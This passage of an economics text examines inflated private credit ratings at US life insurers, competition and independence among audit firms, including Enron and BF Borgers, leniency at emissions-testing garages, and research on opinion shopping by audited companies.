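The insurer's owners still lose money when a bond defaults, so they have good reason to judge its risk accurately themselves. Massachusetts Mutual, which has private ratings on 24% of its rated credit portfolio, says its private lending has outperformed public markets across economic cycles. But an insurer can judge a bond correctly and still prefer a generous rating, because it lets the owners put less of their own money at risk. Losses beyond that money fall on policyholders and guaranty associations.

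### Who pays for the letter

The borrower's side often seems to pay for private letter ratings, though Drexler and Polacek, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, describe them as disclosed only to the investor who pays for them. KBRA, formerly Kroll, is one of three agencies that supply most of the private ratings life insurers use, and it says only that it delivers them to the "engaging entity". In its standard disclaimer, KBRA says it receives payment from "issuers, insurers, guarantors and/or underwriters of debt securities". The insurers on that list are probably companies that guarantee bonds, rather than life insurers that buy them. The disclaimer also covers public ratings, so it suggests but doesn't prove that the borrower's side often pays for private ones.

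Who pays for the rating matters less here than it would elsewhere, because an investor that wants a rating to reduce the capital it must hold has much the same motive as the borrower. By contrast, when investors paid Egan-Jones to warn them about risk, S&P seems to have become stricter.

### How small agencies came to dominate

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) counted about 1,000 private securities rated by Moody's, S&P and Fitch in both 2019 and 2023. Over those four years, the number rated by smaller, specialised agencies rose from about 2,000 to about 7,000, according to Institutional Investor. Life insurers' privately rated holdings grew from $46 billion (1.5% of their bond portfolios) in 2018 to $481 billion (12%) in 2025.

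The larger agencies may have lost this work because they were stricter, but they may also have had little interest in rating thousands of small, unusual loans. Life insurers bought private debt long before the smaller agencies grew, and borrowers often have sound reasons to keep their finances confidential.

### The regulators' own comparison

In June 2024 a report by the NAIC, the state regulators' association, compared private ratings with those of its own Securities Valuation Office, whose analysts grade bonds that have no acceptable agency rating. In 2023, 109 securities moved from the office's grade to a private letter rating, and about 97% of them got a better grade. The average improvement was 2.74 notches, up from 2.375 in 2020, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Private Asset Graders Might Be Easy Graders* (2024). The DESK's *Rules & Ratings* adds that the average was 3.01 notches for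 small agencies and 1.9 for large ones, and that 17 securities rose from junk to investment grade.

An insurer has little reason to replace the office's grade with a worse one, so the 109 securities are not a representative sample. Selection alone could produce part of the gap. Suppose the office and the agencies are both honest, their errors are independent with a standard deviation of one notch, and insurers switch only when the agency's grade is higher. The switch would then raise a security's grade by 1.13 notches on average. For selection alone to produce the full 2.74-notch gap, both sides' errors would need a standard deviation of about 2.4 notches, which is large for honest raters grading the same bond. The office may also be too strict.

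KBRA objected that the sample covered only 109 of 8,152 privately rated securities. The averages also imply that only about 27 of the 109 ratings came from large agencies, so the difference between large and small agencies is uncertain.

Fitch used the figures in December 2024 to argue that smaller agencies were too lenient. KBRA, which had its own business to defend, accused Fitch of chasing market share, and that may be true. In May 2025, the NAIC removed the report from its website for "further editorial work to clarify the analysis presented" (NAIC, 2025). The notice identified no error in the figures, but the NAIC had not published a corrected version by June 2026.

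### Three studies of insurers' holdings

Three groups of researchers have since used the detailed lists of bonds that life insurers file each year. Xuelin Li, Sangmin Oh and Giacomo Ricciardi of Columbia Business School compared privately and publicly rated bonds with the same regulatory grade, and checked which ones insurers later wrote down because they no longer expected to recover the full cost. The privately rated bonds were about twice as likely to suffer such a loss, as if their ratings were two to three notches too high, according to The Royal Gazette's *Ratings understate private-credit investment risk, study finds*. Loss rates were below 1% in both groups, but the years studied were fairly good ones for borrowers. Li, Oh and Ricciardi estimated that insurers would need about $4.5 billion more capital if requirements reflected how the bonds actually performed.

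Agencies also downgraded the privately rated bonds less often, even though more of them went bad. For bonds that also had a public rating, the difference in losses disappeared. Li, Oh and Ricciardi infer that public scrutiny keeps agencies honest. That is plausible, but under 4% of the private holdings had a public rating, and the borrowers that had one may be better known and easier to judge.

Drexler and Polacek compared the yields of about 57,000 securities that life insurers bought between 2020 and 2025. Those with private ratings yielded 1.26 percentage points more than publicly rated ones with the same grade and similar terms. This is roughly the difference in yield between publicly rated A- and BBB- bonds, which are three notches apart.

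A bond can also yield more because it is hard to sell, which a rating is not supposed to measure. So Drexler and Polacek looked separately at defaults and at resale prices. Privately rated securities had a default rate half a percentage point higher, which they equate to about one notch. Among publicly rated bonds, those rated BBB- yielded 0.57 points more than those one notch higher, at BBB. Buyers of an entire privately rated issue would demand about 0.47 points more yield than buyers of an entire publicly rated one. Together these differences account for most of the 1.26 points, though insurers seldom sell a whole issue at once. Privately rated securities may also be harder to sell partly because buyers don't trust the rating.

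The three-notch average is a poor description of the typical private rating, because the yield difference varies widely by type of security. Publicly issued bonds with private ratings yielded 2.22 percentage points more than comparable publicly rated bonds. The difference was 0.59 points for privately placed bonds, which made up about half of the privately rated securities in the sample, and close to zero for privately placed asset-backed securities.

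Insurers seem to have known that privately rated bonds were riskier than their ratings implied. When Drexler and Polacek compared bonds with the same yield instead of the same rating, private ratings no longer predicted extra defaults. Insurers had demanded more interest for the extra risk, but the capital rules did not account for it.

Gschossmann and colleagues compared bonds that the same company issued in the same quarter and found that the privately rated ones had capital charges 1.9 percentage points lower. The comparison controls for the fact that privately rated bonds are more likely to be secured and to mature sooner, which might justify better grades. Charges also fell when a bond switched from a public to a private rating. Yet privately rated bonds yielded about 0.95 percentage points more than publicly rated bonds with the same grade, or an extra $950,000 a year on $100 million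 of bonds.

Gschossmann and colleagues then used the 2021 reform to study demand for private ratings. They calculated how much the new charges would have raised or lowered the capital required for each insurer's existing bonds, and checked which insurers later turned to private ratings. An insurer one standard deviation more exposed to the reform increased the privately rated share of its bonds by 0.77 percentage points, from an average of 1.57% before the reform. Insurers short of capital responded most. After adjusting for inflated ratings, the researchers found that about half of the apparent reduction in portfolio risk disappeared.

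| Study | Comparison | Sample | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Oh and Ricciardi | Later write-downs of bonds with the same regulatory grade | Over $4 trillion of life insurers' assets | Twice as many write-downs, equal to two to three notches |
| Drexler and Polacek | Yields, defaults and resale prices | About 57,000 securities for yields | Yields imply three notches; defaults imply about one |
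| Gschossmann and colleagues | Bonds of one issuer; insurers more and less exposed to the reform | Life insurers' bond holdings through 2024 | Lower capital charges, and more private ratings at exposed insurers |

Drexler and Polacek also found that exposed insurers bought more privately rated bonds, at least among large insurers, but their timing differs from that of Gschossmann and colleagues. They detect an effect by 2018, a year after the NAIC disclosed the new charges, and find that it peaked in 2021 and vanished by 2025. They suggest that tighter disclosure rules caused the decline, but Gschossmann and colleagues see no sign of the effect before the reform and find that it kept growing afterwards. The reform was not the main reason for the growth in private ratings. Gschossmann and colleagues attribute about $33 billion of demand to it by the end of 2024, or 8% of life insurers' privately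 rated bonds.

### KBRA's reply

In KBRA's June 2026 response to the Columbia study, Cox, Giacone and Halverstadt (2026) point out that a write-down is an accounting decision that can come before a default or without one, and that the study weights tiny and huge write-downs equally. They also object that the study applies a two-notch correction to every private rating, although its strongest results concern speculative-grade bonds, about a tenth of the total.

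The first objection is fair, but the other two studies don't rely on write-downs and still find inflated ratings. Drexler and Polacek count a bond as defaulted when it falls into the lowest regulatory grade. An agency that was slow to downgrade would tend to show fewer defaults on this measure, so the measure probably doesn't exaggerate the problem.

Their results also contradict the idea that ratings inflation occurs mainly among speculative-grade bonds. Investment-grade bonds with private ratings defaulted at a rate of 0.43% a year, against 0.09% for those with public ratings. Below investment grade, privately rated bonds defaulted slightly less often, at 0.80% against 0.87%. This undermines KBRA's objection, but it should also reduce our confidence in both studies, since they find inflation in different parts of the market. Only 64 privately rated securities defaulted in Drexler and Polacek's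 sample, so a few borrowers could change the results.

KBRA makes a stronger case that the shortfall is small. It puts the Columbia estimate at about $4 billion, or roughly 0.5% of the industry's capital. Correcting for it would lower the industry's capital from 868% to 830% of the level at which regulators may take control of an insurer. Some insurers affiliated with investment firms such as Apollo, Blackstone and KKR have private ratings on over 20% of their rated credit, compared with about 12% for the industry. But an otherwise typical insurer with twice the average share would be short by only about 1% of its capital. The larger worry is a recession in which many of these bonds fail together, and the data don't include one.

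KBRA also says it applies the same standards to public and private ratings, and points to its record of stable ratings. That record is weak evidence, because an agency that fails to downgrade deteriorating bonds will also have stable ratings.

### Whether competition caused the inflation

The evidence that private ratings were inflated is fairly strong, since yields, defaults, write-downs and comparisons within a single issuer all support it. The evidence that competition caused the inflation is much weaker. The filings do not identify the agency behind each private rating, so none of the three studies can test whether an agency relaxed its standard when a rival entered, as Becker and Milbourn could with Fitch's expansion. Drexler and Polacek conclude that private rating agencies offered better grades to compete aggressively with the established ones, but their data cannot show this.

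The reform results show that insurers with more to gain sought out private ratings, which shopping and catering would explain equally well. The NAIC's comparison is the best direct evidence on agencies, because selection should have raised the grades from large and small agencies alike, and the small ones were still about a notch more generous. But small agencies may rate the securities about which the NAIC's analysts are most cautious. Gschossmann and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Bonsall and coauthors, which found that Egan-Jones's ratings were more optimistically biased.

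When the NAIC proposed letting its analysts override ratings, a growing number of insurers stopped buying deals rated by Kroll and Egan-Jones, according to a letter from the investment bank Piper Sandler quoted in ProgramBusiness' *Insurers Fume at NAIC Proposal that May Crimp Private Investments*. These insurers seem to have been suspicious of the two firms' ratings, though they may just have expected regulators to challenge those ratings first, whether or not the ratings were wrong.

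Rating agencies argue that competition improves quality because regulators and insurers can compare the agencies' records and see which methods work. That comparison requires access to the ratings. A rival cannot easily expose a lenient private letter it has never seen, and the insurer that received the letter gains nothing by complaining. Secrecy and the capital rules could therefore produce inflated ratings even with few agencies. Competition probably increases the inflation by letting an insurer or borrower turn to another agency when one refuses the rating it wants, but nobody has measured by how much.

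The NAIC is in a better position to find out. Insurers have to send it the agencies' reports on their private ratings, so it could track each agency's standards over time.

### The rules now in force

A private rating gets the same capital treatment as a public one, and an agency only has to register as an NRSRO for its ratings to be eligible. Regulators have added conditions since 2018. Insurers must supply proof of each private rating on securities issued from that year on, and update it at least annually. Since 2022 they have also had to file the agency's report explaining the rating. An insurer that cannot produce the report must now treat the bond as if it were rated CCC, which carries a capital charge of 23.8%. For the $100 million BBB bond, required capital would rise from about $1.5 million to $23.8 million.

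Regulators can also reject an individual rating. They adopted this power in 2024, planned to start using it in January 2026, and reported in August 2026 that it was operational. *How Insurance Regulators Ensure Insurers Have Enough Money to Pay Claims* (Sonnichsen, Oppenheim and Dunne, 2026) describes the procedure. A regulator or an NAIC analyst flags a rating that looks unreasonable. If a committee of NAIC analysts agrees, insurers holding the bond have 45 days, or 90 with an extension, to send information. The analysts then grade the bond themselves. If their grade differs from the agency's by at least three notches, they can ask a panel of state regulators to reject the rating. The insurer and the agency may argue their case before the panel votes.

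The three-notch threshold is so high that a rating inflated by 2.74 notches, the average the NAIC found, would usually survive. So would the BBB rating in the earlier example, on a bond that deserved BB+. If regulators reject a rating, the insurer may use another eligible agency's rating if the bond has one, which gives it a reason to get extra ratings. Sonnichsen and colleagues expect regulators to use the power only in "the most egregious circumstances".

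The NAIC is also developing a way to assess the agencies themselves, which could eventually bar those with persistent problems. According to the minutes in NAIC's *Invested Assets (E) Task Force* (2026), the group responsible asked staff in August 2026 to prepare a revised version with the accounting firm PwC after receiving comments. In October, St. Clair (2026) reported in *NAIC proposal hints at wider scrutiny of insurer investments* that life insurers had opposed a separate proposal to change the capital charges on asset-backed securities.

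## Competition among audit firms

A borrower can often decline to publish a rating it dislikes, but a listed company has to publish an audit opinion every year. Replacing the auditor takes time and money, so audit firms compete hardest for the first contract and then usually keep the client for years.

### How audit firms win and keep clients

When the manufacturer wants a new auditor, its audit committee invites a few firms to tender. Each firm studies the business, then proposes a team, a plan of work and a fee. Every audit has to meet the same professional standards, and a 1978 commission on auditors' responsibilities concluded that managers saw "little effective product differentiation" between firms. If so, the fee will often decide which firm wins. Chris Vanover argues in Bloomberg Law's *BF Borgers Collapse Reveals Uncomfortable Truth About Accounting* (2024) that audit firms rely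 too heavily on price to compete and cut corners as a result. Vanover is a former official at the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the auditors of listed American companies. The article, an opinion piece, points to a partner at Marcum who oversaw 75 clients, but it doesn't compare cheap firms with expensive ones.

Outsiders sometimes care who the auditor is, even if managers don't. In *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing*, Simunic and Stein (1986) note that a company often leaves a satisfactory local auditor for a well-known national firm when it first sells shares to the public, reportedly under pressure from the banks underwriting the sale. Simunic and Stein think the company is buying credibility with investors, who rely on the auditor's name because they can't observe the audit itself.

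Once a firm has the contract, the work involved in switching protects it from competitors. A new auditor has to learn the client's systems, and the client's staff have to answer questions that the old auditor had stopped asking. Aier, Jones and Schroeder (2013) suggest that switching can also lower the quality of a company's audits. They found that accounts from the last years of an auditor's tenure were more likely to need correcting later, and infer that auditors put less effort into a client they are about to lose.

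Large companies also have few audit firms to choose from. Mergers reduced the eight biggest firms to six in 1989 and five in 1998, as *Audit Market Competition and Audit Quality* recounts, and the collapse of Arthur Andersen left four in 2002. Since then, American law has limited the consulting a firm can sell to its own audit clients. *Have Second Tier Auditors Impacted Auditor Concentration* observes that a company may already use one big firm for its audit, another for advice and a third for tax, which leaves few others that could take over the audit. A big firm may also prefer to advise a company rather than audit it. *Client Consulting Opportunities and the Reemergence of Big 4 Consulting Practices* reports that companies with greater consulting needs changed auditors more often and were less likely to choose a big four firm as the new one. It finds no evidence that their audits got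 worse.

### The end of the bidding and advertising bans

For much of the twentieth century, American accountants regarded open competition for clients as unprofessional. The code of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants forbade members to submit competitive bids, advertise or approach another firm's clients uninvited. The Justice Department challenged the bidding ban as a restraint of trade, and the institute gave it up in a 1972 settlement. In 1977 the Supreme Court ruled that Arizona could not stop lawyers from advertising their prices for routine work. The institute dropped its own advertising ban the next year and its ban on uninvited approaches in 1979.

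Audit fees seem to have fallen between 1977 and 1981 after adjusting for inflation, according to a study by Michael Maher and three coauthors. There is little sign that the biggest firms were still overcharging by then. Simunic and Stein describe a 1980 study of 397 audits in which the eight largest firms charged no more than their smaller rivals, and perhaps slightly less.

The effect on audit quality is much harder to establish. The rules changed for all the large firms at about the same time, so researchers have no obvious comparison group. The firms' business was also shifting toward consulting and similar services, which grew from 13% of the largest firms' American revenue in 1981 to about half in 1999, by regulators' estimates. Cheaper audits may have encouraged firms to look for profit elsewhere, but companies were also spending more on computers and wanted help with them.

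### Why an auditor would bid below cost

In 1981 the economist Linda DeAngelo explained low-balling as a consequence of the cost of changing auditors. Suppose an auditor who already knows the manufacturer can do each year's audit at a cost of $100,000. A new auditor has to spend another $60,000 in the first year to learn the business, and the change costs the manufacturer $50,000 in disruption. The incumbent can then charge $110,000 a year and make a yearly profit of $10,000.

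If the auditor discounts future money at 10% a year, a profit of 10 a year, starting next year and continuing indefinitely, is worth 10 / 0.10 = 100 today. Firms competing for the audit will therefore accept a loss of up to 100 in the first year. The first audit costs 160, so competition drives the winning bid down to 60.

| | First year | Each later year |
|---|---|---|
| Fee | 60 | 110 |
| Auditor's cost | 160 | 100 |
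| Auditor's profit | −100 | 10 |

The incumbent can't raise its fee above 110, because the manufacturer could then hire a rival for 60, bear 50 of disruption and come out ahead. In general, if r is the discount rate,

yearly profit = (auditor's start-up cost + client's switching cost) × r / (1 + r),

which here is 110 × 0.10 / 1.10 = 10. The number of rivals doesn't appear in the formula. As long as at least two firms bid for the first audit, adding more changes neither the discount nor the later profit. The length of the relationship does matter. If the auditor expected to earn 10 a year for only five more years, that profit would justify a discount of just 38.

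DeAngelo argues that the threat to an auditor's independence comes from the future profit it expects from the client, and would exist even without an initial discount. Regulators have long worried that an auditor who starts with a loss will go easy on the client to earn it back, but that loss is sunk. Suppose one firm lost 100 to win the manufacturer's audit, and another got an identical client for nothing when it took over a smaller practice. Each expects a profit of 10 a year and would lose 100 in present value if its client left, so both have the same reason to give way in a dispute over the accounts.

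Banning the discount could make the problem worse. If a new auditor had to charge at least its first-year cost of 160, switching would cost the manufacturer 210 that year, including the disruption. The incumbent could then charge up to 210 and make 110 a year, so it would have eleven times as much to lose by offending the client.

In practice, an audit partner may not treat the discount as sunk. People often try hard to recover a loss, especially one they persuaded colleagues to accept. A firm with a tight first-year budget may also do less testing, which would harm outsiders even if nobody intended to favour the client. The model needs a large start-up cost, but Simunic and Stein pointed out that nobody had demonstrated one. *A Multiperiod Model and Experimental Evidence of Independence* tested the question in laboratory markets and offers a different explanation. In its model, auditors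 differ in their costs and quality, some participants know more than others, and low-balling and a loss of independence can both occur without any cost of switching.

### Why many clients can make a firm more independent

An audit firm that gives way to one client risks losing its others. Suppose each client is worth 100 in future profit, and a firm that gives way has a 10% chance of being exposed and losing all its other clients. With 50 other clients, its expected loss is 0.10 × 50 × 100 = 500, more than the 100 it keeps by giving way. With only five, the expected loss is 50, so giving way pays. DeAngelo compared the profits from other clients to a collateral bond that the firm forfeits if it is caught cheating, and concluded that larger firms should be more independent.

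The argument depends on clients being similar in size. If the client in dispute were worth 1,000, even the firm with 50 other clients would have reason to give in to it. The argument also depends on clients leaving an auditor once outsiders stop trusting it. Arthur Andersen and BF Borgers show two ways the bond can fail.

### Arthur Andersen and Enron

In 2000 Enron, the Houston energy company, paid Andersen $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other work. The total was less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue the following year, which was about $9.3 billion. The firm as a whole therefore had more to lose by endangering the rest of its business than by refusing Enron. But it approved accounts going back to 1997 that Enron had to correct in November 2001, a few weeks before filing for bankruptcy. Andersen was convicted in 2002 because its staff had destroyed Enron documents. The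 Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, long after the firm had lost its clients.

The Andersen staff who dealt with Enron had much more at stake in that one client than the firm as a whole did. Enron was the Houston office's most important account, and the career of David Duncan, the partner in charge, depended on it. In February 2001 senior Andersen partners discussed whether to keep Enron, noted that its fees could reach $100 million a year, and decided to keep it. Carl Bass, a member of the group that advised Andersen's auditors on difficult accounting questions, had objected to some of Enron's accounting. In March, after Enron complained, Andersen took him off Enron matters.

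Rivalry among audit firms probably played a small part in Andersen's failure at Enron. Andersen had been Enron's auditor since the 1980s, and there is little evidence that a competitor was offering to be more lenient. Enron could also have put pressure on Andersen without changing auditors, by buying less consulting from it. Having fewer rivals would not have removed that pressure, but separating the Houston partners' pay from Enron's fees might have helped.

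However, audit offices don't usually seem to favour their biggest clients. *Does Size Matter?* (2000) examined how a client's importance to the local office affected auditors' decisions. Among companies at risk of failure, larger clients were more likely to get a going-concern opinion. Larger clients in general also reported smaller accruals, the accounting adjustments that managers can use to shift profit between years. Auditors may be stricter with large clients because a large client's failure brings more lawsuits and publicity. These findings are averages, so they don't rule out a few disastrous exceptions, and Enron's fees were unusually large.

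### A cheap auditor with hundreds of clients

BF Borgers, an audit firm in a Denver suburb, specialised in small listed companies that wanted a low fee. According to Vanover, its listed clients increased from 80 in 2019 to 173 in January 2024. The Irish Times' *US regulator shuts down Trump Media auditor over massive fraud* (2024) reports that this was the eighth-largest client list of any American audit firm, although Borgers had 50 staff, ten of them certified accountants. Its owner, Ben Borgers, signed more than 140 audit opinions in a year, which left fewer than two working days for each.

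In May 2024 the SEC charged the audit firm BF Borgers with fraud in audits and reviews that 369 clients had used in more than 1,500 filings (SEC 2024). At least three-quarters of the filings relied on work that didn't meet professional standards. On the instructions of the firm's owner, Benjamin Borgers, staff copied the previous year's working papers and changed the dates. The papers recorded planning meetings and reviews that had never happened. The firm and Borgers agreed to pay $14 million in penalties and accepted a permanent ban from auditing listed companies, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

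With so many clients, Borgers should have had a large bond at stake. But its poor record was public before the SEC acted, and clients stayed. Fortune (2024) reported in April that the PCAOB had found multiple deficiencies in every Borgers audit it reviewed in its last two annual inspections, and that a Canadian regulator had also found violations. Trump Media, Donald Trump's social media company, still said it would keep the firm after its shares began trading. It had gone public by merging with a listed shell company, and Fortune noted that companies that do this often keep their old auditor.

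Many of Borgers's clients probably wanted an audit opinion mainly because the law required one. Their investors may never have looked up the auditor, or may have cared more about the company's prospects than its accounts. Such clients had little reason to leave until the SEC banned Borgers and its opinions could no longer meet the legal requirement.

An auditor who barely looks at the books will rarely object to them, so clients who paid Borgers's low fee also got a lenient audit, though the SEC didn't accuse Borgers of approving particular accounts to please particular clients. The case doesn't show how common this is among cheap auditors, and a client comparing bids could hardly tell such a firm from one that charges less because it is efficient.

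### Does concentration make audits better or worse?

Most studies of rivalry between auditors compare American metropolitan areas. They often measure competition with the Herfindahl index, which is the sum of the squares of the audit firms' market shares. Four firms with equal shares give an index of 4 × 0.25² = 0.25, and a single firm gives an index of 1. Researchers treat a higher index as a sign of less competition, then check whether companies in areas with a higher index publish better accounts.

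Newton, Wang and Wilkins (2013), in *Does a Lack of Choice Lead to Lower Quality?*, found that companies in areas with more competition between auditors were more likely to issue restatements, or corrections to published accounts, that resulted from a failure to apply the accounting rules. They describe the effect as both economically and statistically significant. *Internal Control Opinion Shopping and Audit Market Competition* (2016), by Newton, Persellin and colleagues, found that companies shopped for favourable opinions mainly in competitive markets.

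Boone, Khurana and Raman (2012), in *Audit Market Concentration and Auditor Tolerance for Earnings Management*, reached the opposite conclusion. Suppose analysts expect a company to earn $1.00 a share and it is on course for $0.98. If its managers lower their estimate of how many customers will fail to pay their bills, they can add three cents to earnings per share and beat the forecast. Among companies that would have missed analysts' forecasts between 2003 and 2009 without such adjustments, those in areas with a more concentrated audit market were more likely to meet or beat them. This held after the researchers allowed for differences in audit fees and for the possibility that other features of the market caused the concentration. Across a wider group of companies, concentration also went with more results just above the forecast instead of just below it. Boone and colleagues suggest that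 auditors with little competition become complacent.

Both measures of quality have serious weaknesses. A restatement happens only if someone finds a mistake. If companies in competitive markets change auditors more often, new auditors may find more of their predecessors' mistakes, and researchers would then mistake good auditing for bad. Boone and colleagues had to estimate which adjustments were discretionary. Some of these may have been reasonable, and an auditor has no duty to make a company miss its forecast.

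The two results could also both be correct. Auditors with few rivals might let clients skew estimates slightly but still prevent outright breaches of the rules, especially if they can charge enough to do thorough work. Restatements are probably the better guide to harm, because they involve accounts that were actually wrong. The evidence therefore leans slightly towards competition being harmful, but not enough to justify protecting the big four from new rivals.

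Most audits may be sound whether competition among firms is strong or weak. Doxey, Mathews and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Audit Quality*, define audit quality by whether the auditor's opinion was accurate, and conclude that the quality of listed companies' audits is higher than generally thought. Regulators have called this definition simplistic, and it does give credit to an auditor who did poor work for a client whose accounts happened to be right. But if few clean opinions are wrong, competition could change the rate of wrong opinions by a large proportion and still affect only a small number of companies.

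### Why a city's market shares say little about rivalry

Suppose four audit firms each earn $25 million a year in a city, giving a Herfindahl index of 0.25. A multinational then moves its headquarters there and pays one of them $100 million a year. That firm's share rises to 62.5% and the index to about 0.44, even though the other companies in the city have the same choice of auditors as before.

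The index can also make a market look more competitive than it is. Only two of the four firms may have enough banking experience to audit a bank, and one of those may be ruled out because it sells the bank consulting. The bank then has one realistic choice, even in a city that is competitive according to the index. A small manufacturer in the same city might have a dozen choices, including firms in the next city that don't appear in the local figures.

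Audit quality may also affect market shares. If a good auditor attracts more clients, the audit market in its city becomes more concentrated, and researchers could wrongly attribute its good work to a lack of competition. Companies in cities with many audit firms also tend to differ from those in cities with few, and controls for size and industry may not capture all the differences.

Persellin and colleagues added two measures based on the gap in local market share between a company's current auditor and its closest competitor. The reasoning is that an auditor faces less pressure when its nearest rival is far smaller. These measures are an improvement because they describe a particular auditor's position instead of giving every auditor in the city the same score, but they still don't show whether the rival wants the client or could do the work.

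### More garages, more passes

Car emissions tests offer a much clearer measure of local rivalry. New York State requires cars to pass a test at a licensed private garage, which the driver chooses and pays. The outsiders are the people who breathe the exhaust. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 garages from 2007 to 2010. The state fixed the price at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages couldn't compete on price. They had more to gain from later repair work, which could be worth thousands of dollars a year, and drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return the next year.

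Bennett and colleagues counted each garage's rivals within 0.2 miles, or about two city blocks. After they controlled for the car's make, model, age and mileage, and for the neighbourhood and year, each additional rival raised the chance of passing by about 0.09 percentage points. Only about 7% of cars failed, so this increase turned roughly one in 80 failures into a pass. The effect of each extra rival got smaller but remained positive up to the sixth.

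Bennett and colleagues checked whether garages in busy areas had simply seen cleaner cars or learned tricks from their neighbours. They looked at 442 garages that belonged to city governments, universities and utilities and tested only their own vehicles. These garages had no customers to lose, and having more garages nearby did not make them more lenient.

Competition increased leniency more for older cars, which were easier to pass dishonestly, as we would expect if garages were cheating. A mechanic can erase a car's stored fault codes just before the inspection, but this also resets indicators that take many miles of driving to recover. Cars from 2000 or earlier could pass with two indicators still unset, and newer cars with only one. Competition had little effect on luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch garages.

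New garages were more lenient than established ones when they faced competition. They had few regular customers and could not attract more by cutting the price, so a reputation for easy passes was one of the few ways they could compete.

Competition explained only part of the fraud. Six extra rivals would turn about one failure in 13 into a pass, if each had the average effect. Earlier studies of older tests in California, Mexico and New York estimated that garages fraudulently passed between 20% and 50% of the cars that should have failed. The tests differ, and the comparison probably understates the total effect of competition, because a garage with no rival within two blocks may have a competitor half a mile away. But garages evidently had reasons to please their customers even where rivals were scarce.

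The study is stronger evidence that competition causes leniency than any comparison of audit markets, because it counts rivals precisely and includes garages that had no customers to win. It applies best to clients like those of Borgers, who need a certificate to satisfy a rule and have few outsiders checking who issued it. It applies less well to large companies, whose lenders give them a reason to want a respected auditor.

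Bennett and colleagues suggest that garages compete through leniency partly because their prices are fixed. The accountants' old ban on competitive bidding also restricted price competition, so reviving it to protect quality could encourage auditors to please clients in other ways.

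## Opinion shopping by audited companies

A listed company that dislikes its auditor's view can try another auditor, though switching takes time and regulators are watching. A 1988 SEC rule, quoted in *Do Managers Successfully Shop for Compliant Auditors?* (DeFond, Zhang and Zhao, 2018), defines this practice, opinion shopping, as the search for an auditor who will support an accounting treatment that helps the company meet its reporting goals, "even though that treatment might frustrate reliable reporting". A company that changes auditors to pay less or get better service is not opinion shopping.

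### A clean opinion or a favourable treatment

The SEC's definition covers accounting treatments, meaning how a company records a transaction or makes an estimate. Researchers have mostly studied the narrower practice of changing auditors to get a clean opinion, such as one without a going-concern warning. Shopping for a treatment may leave no trace in the opinion itself, because the old auditor would also have signed a clean opinion, but on less flattering figures.

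*Auditor Changes and Opinion Shopping* (Rietberg, 1988) gives the example of a manufacturer that has to spend heavily for several years on a new technology and doesn't want the cost to depress its results. It sets up a subsidiary to do the research and sells the shares to outside investors, but it dominates the subsidiary's board and lends it money in exchange for notes that it can convert into shares. The manufacturer's auditor says the research is really the manufacturer's own, so the two companies must combine their accounts. A second audit firm is willing to keep the accounts separate. The first auditor won't change its mind, and the SEC won't accept a qualified opinion, so the manufacturer hires the second firm.

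In 1985 the SEC alleged that Broadview Financial had overstated its revenue and profit by about $4 million. Broadview had gone to four of the eight largest audit firms, in addition to its own auditor, before it found one that agreed with its accounting. It corrected the accounts without admitting or denying the charge. As with ratings, asking that many firms would have given Broadview a good chance of finding one that agreed, even if they had all answered honestly.

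Accountants sometimes compare opinion shopping to a patient getting a second medical opinion. Rietberg replies that a patient wants the truth and has to live with the result, whereas a company shopping for an opinion already knows which answer it wants, and outsiders will rely on that answer. That is a good objection in the worst cases, but auditors make mistakes, and a company whose auditor is wrong has a legitimate reason to look elsewhere.

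### Pressure without a switch

Suppose the auditor thinks the manufacturer should set aside $5 million for customers who won't pay their bills, and management wants to set aside $3 million. The auditor suspects that a rival would accept the lower figure. If it insists on $5 million, it may lose the client to that rival, and investors will see the $3 million figure anyway. The auditor may therefore talk itself into thinking that $3 million is defensible. This can happen without management making any threat or the company changing auditors.

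Rietberg suspected that this kind of pressure was much more common than switches. It is also much harder to detect. Since 1988 an American company that changes auditors has had to disclose any serious disagreements with the old auditor in the previous two years, and whether it consulted the new one beforehand about specific accounting questions. A company that gets its way without changing auditors doesn't have to make these disclosures. Even a company that switches can avoid a consultation it would have to report because, as DeFond and colleagues point out, its managers can look at what a prospective auditor has allowed its other clients to do.

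### Why early studies found little

The early American studies checked whether companies that changed auditors after a bad opinion got a better one from the new auditor. New auditors were no more likely to give one, and some researchers concluded that opinion shopping was futile. Lennox (2002) argues in *Opinion Shopping and Audit Committees* that this was the wrong comparison.

Comparing a company's audit opinions before and after it changes auditors can miss the benefit of switching, because companies that switch are often in decline. Suppose a company had a 50% chance of a going-concern warning last year and has lost money since. The chance would now be 80% with its old auditor and 60% with a new one. The comparison would show the risk rising from 50% to 60%, even though switching cut it by 20 percentage points. It would also leave out companies that keep a lenient auditor because they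 expect any replacement to be stricter.

### Lennox's method

In a study published in 2000, Lennox compared the opinion each company could expect if it kept its auditor with the one it could expect if it switched. The first step is to estimate how a company's chance of a bad opinion depends on its condition and on whether it switches. A simplified version, with invented numbers, is

chance of a bad opinion = Φ(−1.6 + 1.8L + 0.4S − 0.9LS),

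where L is 1 if the company got a bad opinion last year and 0 if it didn't, and S is 1 if it switches and 0 if it stays. Φ is the same bell-curve function as in the earlier calculation for CDOs. Real versions add the company's size, losses, debts and so on. The last term allows last year's opinion to matter less to a new auditor than to the old one.

The second step is to calculate both chances for every company, including the chance for the choice it didn't make.

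| Company | Bad opinion last year | Chance of a bad opinion if it stays | Chance if it switches | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 57.9% | 38.2% | −19.7 points |
| B | No | 5.5% | 11.5% | +6.0 points |

Company A would improve its chances by leaving its auditor, and company B by staying. The third step is to test whether companies behave accordingly:

chance of switching = Φ(a + b × difference + other reasons to switch).

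If b is negative, companies like A leave their auditors more often than their other characteristics would predict, and companies like B leave less often. Both patterns count as opinion shopping, so a company can shop successfully by keeping its current auditor.

Lennox applied the method to British companies from 1988 to 1994 and found that the difference was a highly significant predictor of switching. The companies would have received bad opinions more often if they had made the opposite choice about whether to switch auditors. When Lennox left out the companies that had kept their auditors, the evidence of opinion shopping disappeared, which suggests that the early American studies had found nothing because of their method. Lennox also found opinion shopping among American companies from 1996 to 1998, despite their stricter disclosure rules, and estimated that it motivated 17% of auditor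 dismissals.

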